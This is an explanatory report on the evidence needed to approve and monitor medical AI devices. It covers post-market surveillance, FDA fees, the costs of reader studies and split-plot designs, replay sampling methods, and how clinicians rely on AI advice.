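The history of the first Epic Sepsis Model is a good argument for requiring stricter evidence before release, because hospitals don't reliably stop using a tool after bad results once it is part of their routine. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before an independent test showed that it performed poorly, and many organizations kept using it for years after Epic released a better version.

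Comparisons are also easier before a tool is released. Once clinicians have it, researchers may have to rely on statistical adjustments, as they did with PRAIM and TREWS. A reader study or an experiment with planted errors avoids these adjustments and puts no patient at risk, so a regulator can require one without delaying care for long.

Ordinary incident reports may also miss the harm that matters most here, when a doctor follows a wrong recommendation. The hospital is likely to record this as the doctor's mistake, because the software worked as designed and the doctor made the decision. A manufacturer could then receive no complaints about a device that regularly misleads doctors.

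One reason to rely more on evidence gathered after approval is that laboratory studies miss some effects, such as emergency doctors' declining use of the SHAKED tool. Patients, clinical practice and the software also change after approval, so Rademakers and colleagues want continued evaluation of every AI device, including those with extensive trials. They suggest building the measurement into the software, which is easier than building it into a hip implant.

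Delaying devices can also harm patients. Rademakers and colleagues point out that excessive demands could deprive patients of useful tools, and that manufacturers may decide not to sell in the EU at all. In their survey, 88% of the experts agreed that low-risk devices with a clear benefit could go on sale with less evidence if formal follow-up was required.

This disagreement depends partly on whether monitoring after release can detect harm. Suppose a premarket trial would take two years, and experts think there is an 80% chance that the device prevents 100 serious injuries a year and a 20% chance that it causes 300. Releasing it now prevents an expected 20 injuries a year (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300), or 40 over the two years. If monitoring then shows whether the device is harmful, as the trial would have done, early release was the better choice. But if monitoring can't detect the harm, the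 device stays on the market and causes an expected 60 injuries a year that the trial would have prevented, which cancels the early gain eight months after the trial would have ended.

Early release is therefore easier to defend for devices whose harms someone would notice and could stop. Noticing and stopping harm requires records of who saw the device's output and what they did, a comparison group, and a regulator willing to withdraw the device. The EU's rules on such records will be looser than planned. The July regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring high-risk AI systems after release and replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. Manufacturers can fit their monitoring plans to their own organizations, but regulators may find it harder to compare devices.

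The July regulation also extends the AI Act's provisions on testing in real-world conditions to high-risk products such as medical devices, subject to safeguards and to the device laws' own rules on clinical studies. A manufacturer could use such a test to measure uptake, overrides and time per case in a few hospitals before selling the device widely.

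## What the evidence costs to produce and to assess

The money spent on measuring how clinicians use a device and checking the results pays for clinicians' time, cases with a confirmed diagnosis, software to show the AI's output, patient follow-up and statistics. For a reader study, clinicians' time is the easiest to estimate. If 15 readers each judge 200 cases with and without AI, they make 6,000 readings (15 × 200 × 2). At an assumed three minutes each, that takes 300 hours, or 20 hours per reader.

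The total depends heavily on the type of scan. The 6,000 readings would take about 244 hours at the average chest X-ray times that Khosravi and Huo give, but 1,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

Studies of computer-aided detection often need 10 to 20 readers and 100 to 300 patients, according to *Reducing the Number of Reader Interpretations in MRMC Studies*. If each reader reads every case with and without the aid, that makes 2,000 to 12,000 readings, so the example is mid-sized. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology rules, describes a study of a chest X-ray device in which 24 readers judged 238 cases with and without AI, for a total of about 11,400 readings. Academic studies are often far smaller. In the 2014 review of 51 reader studies, 69% had fewer than ten readers. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, a 2026 study, three surgeons read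 50 X-rays.

Studies need many readings mainly because the expected gain is small. In *MRMCsamplesize*, Robert, Sathyamurthy and Putha recommend at least five readers and say that researchers typically plan for a gain in AUC of 0.04 to 0.06. All three work for Qure.ai, which sells medical AI. By their formula, a study planned for a gain of 0.04 needs more than twice as many cases as one planned for 0.06 with the same readers.

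Each case also needs a reliable answer. If five experts each label 200 cases at three minutes per case, that adds 50 hours of expert time. When the answer comes from a biopsy or years of follow-up, using past cases avoids the wait, but someone still has to trace the records.

In a trial in routine care, clinicians are treating the patients anyway, so their time adds less to the cost. Software integration costs more, because the AI has to run inside the hospital's live record system, appear only for the right patients or clinicians, and log what clinicians do. Follow-up can also take years. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, had to count cancers diagnosed up to two years after screening.

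### Published prices

Regulators' fees are the easiest prices to find. The table gives the FDA's fees for fiscal 2027, taken from its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. They are about 10% higher than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

| Application | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo (a new type of device with low or moderate risk) | $191,020 | $47,755 |
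| Premarket approval (the highest-risk devices) | $636,732 | $159,183 |

These fees cover the review but not the cost of producing the evidence. At an assumed $200 an hour, paying the 15 readers in the example would cost $60,000, about twice the standard 510(k) fee. That excludes the cost of confirming diagnoses and analyzing the results.

Total prices for a reader study, a randomized trial or an EU certification are harder to find. Shrestha (2026), in *How much will an FDA Clearance Cost?*, puts the submission costs of 35 AI clearances at $51.2 million, or about $1.5 million each. This evidence is weak because the article appears on the website of Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with such submissions, and the figure may be based on an assumed cost per clearance instead of companies' accounts. The sample also covers only publicly traded companies.

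*Machine Learning in Health Care* reports that one institution spent $220,000 to develop, validate and integrate a tool that identifies patients at high risk of needing dialysis. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* (2025) projects costs of $1 million in the first year for integration, training and compliance, then $200,000 a year for maintenance. Staff to respond to the predictions would cost another $112,765 a year.

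Neither figure separates out the cost of measuring how clinicians use the tool. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a 2026 review of AI for cancer teams, estimates that ongoing validation and quality checks take 15% to 25% of implementation costs. None of the studies it covers compared the full technical cost with measured savings in time or gains in accuracy. A hospital therefore can't look up the likely dollar cost of an additional correct decision, even where researchers have measured the time.

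### What assessors have to check

A well-run study may still have tested the AI in the wrong situation. Suppose 15 chest specialists do better with an AI while reading selected X-rays in a quiet room. An assessor has to decide whether this supports selling the AI to emergency doctors who will see its output on a small screen during a night shift. The readers, cases, interface and workflow all differ from the intended use, and the assessor has no formula for estimating how much accuracy would be lost as a result.

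Oala and colleagues say an audit team needs technical, clinical and regulatory expertise. Professional auditors have limited time and budgets, so a checklist should mark the items to examine first. Missing information makes an audit harder. For example, if nobody recorded which scanner took each image, an auditor can't test whether the model works equally well on images from different scanners.

Manufacturers' mistakes also add to assessors' work. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, explains why the FDA rejected the petition to exempt some radiology software from review in April 2026. The agency looked at every clearance it had granted over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection, and found that it had put every submission on hold at some point, always partly because of faults in the performance testing or its results. Many of the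 manufacturers already had an earlier product on the market. The FDA also argued that experience with one device may not carry over to the next, because a different use may need different expertise, data and reference diagnoses.

Health technology assessors, who advise health systems on whether a product is worth buying, have to consider more than its accuracy. In *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, Jacob, Brasier and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and drew up 28 criteria, which cover workflow, trust, training and cost as well as accuracy. They conclude that many assessors lack the necessary training and that traditional methods struggle to keep up with AI. They propose faster assessments, among other changes, but having to assess 28 criteria may make this difficult.

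Hospitals then have to judge whether the evidence applies to their own staff and patients. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or had built their own models. The researchers suggested that other hospitals may do less because of cost, lack of technical skills and lack of financial incentives. Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025) reports that Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, didn't believe a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. That seems too sweeping if it includes testing accuracy on local patients, which some hospitals have done by running models silently, but it is more plausible for the harder task of measuring how a model affects clinicians' decisions.

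### Testing again after an update

An assessor's conclusion applies to one version of the model, and testing each further version can multiply the readings. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, a 2026 study, compared two settings of chest X-ray software, one that catches more disease and one that raises fewer false alarms. In each of two sessions a month apart, six radiologists read every case unaided and then with one of the settings, so each radiologist read each case four times. The second unaided reading let the researchers compare each setting with unaided work from the same session. The same design would double the readings in the 15-reader example to 12,000, which would take 600 hours.

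A developer could save most of this by first running the old and new versions on the 200 cases without clinicians. If the output changes in 20 cases, the readers could judge those 20 again, mixed with 20 unchanged ones. That takes 600 assisted readings, or 30 hours. This works only if readers respond to unchanged output as they did before. They may not if the new version raises fewer false alarms and they start to trust all its alarms more. The 20 unchanged cases provide a rough check for such a shift.

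In its reply to the petition, the FDA suggested that manufacturers make more use of predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new submission for each one. This saves paperwork but not necessarily reader studies, since a plan could still require one when the output changes substantially. Oala and colleagues expect these plans to bring faster updates and possibly more frequent audits.

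A model's performance can also change without an update. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money, Turns Out To Require* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System that prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with cancer patients. During the pandemic, it became seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Staff discovered this in a routine check, which required paid staff time.

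### Dividing the cases among readers

The most obvious saving is to collect fewer readings. In a split-plot design, researchers divide both the readers and the cases into groups, and each group of readers judges only its own cases, with and without AI. With five groups, each group of three readers judges 40 cases, so the example needs 1,200 readings (5 × 3 × 40 × 2) instead of 6,000.

The study loses some precision, but much less than the drop in readings suggests, because it still has 15 readers and 200 cases. A fifteenth reading of the same case adds less information than a first reading of a new one. The standard errors below use the same variances as the earlier six-reader example.

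| Design | Confirmed cases | Cases per reader | Readings | Hours | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reader judges every case | 200 | 200 | 6,000 | 300 | 1.9 points |
| Five groups, same cases | 200 | 40 | 1,200 | 60 | 2.4 points |
| Five groups, more cases | 370 | 74 | 2,220 | 111 | 1.9 points |

Adding 170 cases restores the original precision and still saves 189 hours of reading. The design is therefore cheaper if confirming each extra case costs less than paying a reader for about 67 minutes. That is likely when the disease is common and patients routinely have a biopsy, but not when researchers have to search several hospitals for each case.

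Dividing a study into two groups usually saves more readings than any further division. *Reducing the Number of Reader Interpretations in MRMC Studies* starts with 20 readers who all judge 200 cases, for 8,000 readings. In one of its scenarios, two groups give the same statistical power with 5,280 readings and 264 cases, so each extra case saves about 43 readings. Three groups need only 4,400 readings but 330 cases, so each further case saves only about 13. The saving is smaller if the AI's effect hardly varies from case to case, because extra cases then add little.

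Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018), in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*, recommend choosing whichever mix of readings and cases is least burdensome. The statistical analysis is not an obstacle, since Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis (2012), in *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, found three valid methods with nearly identical power. Regulators may still object, because health authorities often expect every reader to judge every case, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, although Chen, Gong and Gallas all worked at the FDA. A manufacturer would be wise to ask regulators which designs they accept before recruiting readers.

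Researchers can also go too far in dividing cases among readers. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers judged 30 prostate scans each, so 480 scans took only 960 readings. But no two readers judged the same scan, so the researchers couldn't tell whether poor results came from hard scans or weak readers. *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes a remedy that takes little extra work. Researchers divided 188 cases among 18 experienced readers and gave 93 of the cases to a second reader, which let them measure how often readers agreed.

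### Judging only some cases again

In routine use a hospital records only assisted results. Khosravi and Huo call their method of redoing some of the cases TEAM-DESIGN, and each redone case a replay. It starts with a small pilot in which researchers collect all three results for every case (assisted, unaided and model alone). From the pilot, they learn to predict the missing results and see which comparison will be harder to settle. Each new case then gets one chance of a replay by an unaided clinician and another of a replay by the model alone:

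Chance of a replay = √(λ × s ÷ (η × d² × c))

Here, s is the expected squared error in predicting the missing result, c is the cost of the replay, and d is the distance between the estimated gain and the smallest gain the hospital would accept. The weight λ moves money toward the comparison that needs more evidence, and η scales all the chances to fit the budget. Each chance must stay between a small minimum and 1.

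The square root comes from balancing the expected cost of a replay against the uncertainty from a missing result. Doubling the chance of a replay doubles that cost and halves that uncertainty, so each further increase removes less uncertainty. A case whose result is four times as hard to predict, as measured by s, therefore gets twice the chance of a replay, and one that costs four times as much to replay gets half the chance.

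The analysis then corrects for errors in the predictions. Suppose an assisted decision is right (1), the predicted chance that an unaided clinician would also be right is 0.7, and the chance of a replay is 0.2. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With a replay, the prediction error is multiplied by five (1 ÷ 0.2), because only one in five such cases is replayed. The estimate becomes −1.2 if the unaided clinician is right and 3.8 if not. If unaided clinicians are right in only half of such cases, the average over many cases, replayed or not, is 0.5, which is the true gain. Poor predictions therefore make the result less precise but don't bias it.

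Khosravi and Huo tested the method on simulated software tasks, 500 in the pilot and 3,000 in the main evaluation. They compared it with Neyman allocation, a standard method that accounts for prediction difficulty and cost but not for which comparison is closer to failing. The table shows how often each method correctly concluded that the person and the AI together beat both alternatives.

| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation |
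|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder | 77.1% | 65.1% |
| Both about equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| One harder, human replays cost 5 times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% |
| One harder, human replays cost 10 times as much | 37.6% | 37.0% |

When the comparisons are about equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN does worse because a noisy pilot can make it spend too much on one of them. Its advantage also nearly disappears when human replays are very expensive, as they often are in medicine.

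The budget in these simulations was 1,200 replays, compared with 6,000 to redo every case both ways. It excluded the pilot, which needs another 1,000 replays. The saving is still large for 3,000 cases. With only 1,000 cases, the pilot alone would take half as many replays as redoing everything, and neither method reached the right conclusion in more than about 31% of runs.

Khosravi and Huo also built a test from real chest X-ray readings, shifting the average results so that the comparison with the model was the harder one. With a fifth of the full budget, TEAM-DESIGN's typical error in estimating the gain over the model was 0.0104, compared with 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. The gain was only about 0.01, so even TEAM-DESIGN's estimate was too imprecise to be much use.

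Many hospitals may not need the full method. If the software stores the model's answer for every case, a hospital only has to collect the unaided readings. The whole budget then goes to a single comparison, and the square-root rule gives each case the same chance of selection as Neyman allocation. The hospital still benefits from selecting cases at random with known probabilities, and from having unaided readers spend more time on the unpredictable cases.

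### Predicting what clinicians will do

A developer could also try to predict assisted performance without new readings. The simplest model of clinician behavior uses the two reliance rates from the earlier example of Clinician A, who keeps 80% of the answers that only A got right and adopts 60% of those that only the model got right:

Predicted correct decisions = both right + 0.8 × only the clinician right + 0.6 × only the model right

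After an update, the developer could run the new model on the same cases, recount the three groups and apply the same rates. This works only if the rates stay the same.

They can differ greatly even within one tool. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers in all, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Overall, they adopted 64.3% of the correct advice when they had been wrong and resisted 64.6% of the incorrect advice when they had been right. The rates were very different when the physicians judged that a source cited with the advice supported it:

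| | Correct advice adopted | Incorrect advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

Suppose an updated model and a clinician are both right in 700 of 1,000 cases, only the model is right in 200, and only the clinician is right in 50. The rates without a supporting citation give a predicted assisted accuracy of 81%, and the rates with one give 87%. A developer who measured reliance before adding citations to the interface could therefore mispredict accuracy by six percentage points, which is more than the benefit of many tools. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who already found the advice convincing may have been more likely to say that the source supported it.

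A developer could simulate clinicians by instructing a language model to act as a junior doctor, showing it the AI's advice and recording its decisions. This could produce 6,000 simulated readings at little cost. Published comparisons of simulated and real clinicians on the same cases are hard to find, so there is no good basis for saying how closely their decisions match. A simulated doctor could make the same mistakes as the AI it is checking, especially if both come from similar models. It also won't get tired or leave the AI's output unopened unless the developer builds in those behaviours, which requires already knowing how often they occur among real doctors.

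Developers could test a simulation on the public chest X-ray data, which record radiologists' decisions with and without AI. The simulation should reproduce how often radiologists accept right and wrong advice as well as their average accuracy, because the average can match even if the simulated radiologists trust the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Even an imperfect simulation could save money if researchers use it to generate the predictions that Khosravi and Huo's method corrects. Real clinicians would judge a random sample of the cases, and researchers would use their answers to correct the simulation's errors.

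### Who should pay, and whether cost favors large firms

Manufacturers are the obvious candidates to pay for evidence before approval, since they choose what to claim and earn money from sales. But they also choose the readers, cases and comparison, so assessors have to look for choices that flatter the product. The manufacturer could instead pay an independent laboratory to run the study, with a design the regulator has agreed to.

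Hospitals are expected to test AI tools locally but have limited money to do so. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) explains that these tools are usually a new cost to a hospital's technology budget and often bring in no new revenue. If hospitals have to pay for all local testing, the poorest may do the least testing before adopting a tool.

Hospitals could save clinicians' time by sharing studies. If 100 hospitals each repeated the 15-reader study, it would take 300 hours of clinicians' time per hospital, but sharing one study would take three. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) describes a plan by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, for a network of "assurance labs" to test AI systems and monitor them in use. A shared laboratory could test how readers respond to a model's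 errors, but each hospital would still have to measure its own alert load and uptake, which depend on staffing and local software.

High fixed costs favor large firms. If the evidence for a clearance costs $1.5 million, a company with 500 hospital customers needs to recover $3,000 from each, while one with ten needs to recover $150,000 from each. The FDA's small-business discount saves $21,490 on a 510(k) submission, less than 2% of the $1.5 million. The FDA plans to lower submission fees under its next fee program, with reductions and waivers for qualifying US small businesses, but this wouldn't reduce the cost of readers or confirmed cases.

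Cutting requirements can favor established firms too. Harrison.ai, the radiology company whose petition the FDA rejected, had needed eight clearances to cover 12 uses, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from*. Its petition would have let a manufacturer with one cleared device sell similar ones without a new 510(k), in exchange for more monitoring after release. A newcomer would still have had to pay for a full first submission, while established competitors could have skipped submissions for similar devices. The American College of Radiology noted that the exemption would also have let companies use alternatives to reader studies. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai says it wanted to get better diagnostic support to physicians sooner, not to reduce safeguards.

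Smaller companies would gain more from cheaper ways to produce the same evidence. A shared set of confirmed cases, with clinicians' unaided readings recorded, would save each company much of the cost of a reader study. Someone would have to keep the cases secret from developers and replace them regularly, or companies could train their models on them.

Manufacturers have little commercial reason to pay for large trials. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of 1,059 cleared radiology devices had a registered trial, which the researchers attribute partly to misaligned financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several centers. A company that runs a trial bears the whole cost, but competitors with similar products may also benefit from the result. Public money is easiest to justify for such trials, particularly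 when they address questions that no single manufacturer has reason to ask, such as whether a screening program should keep two radiologists, use one with AI, or let the AI clear some scans by itself.
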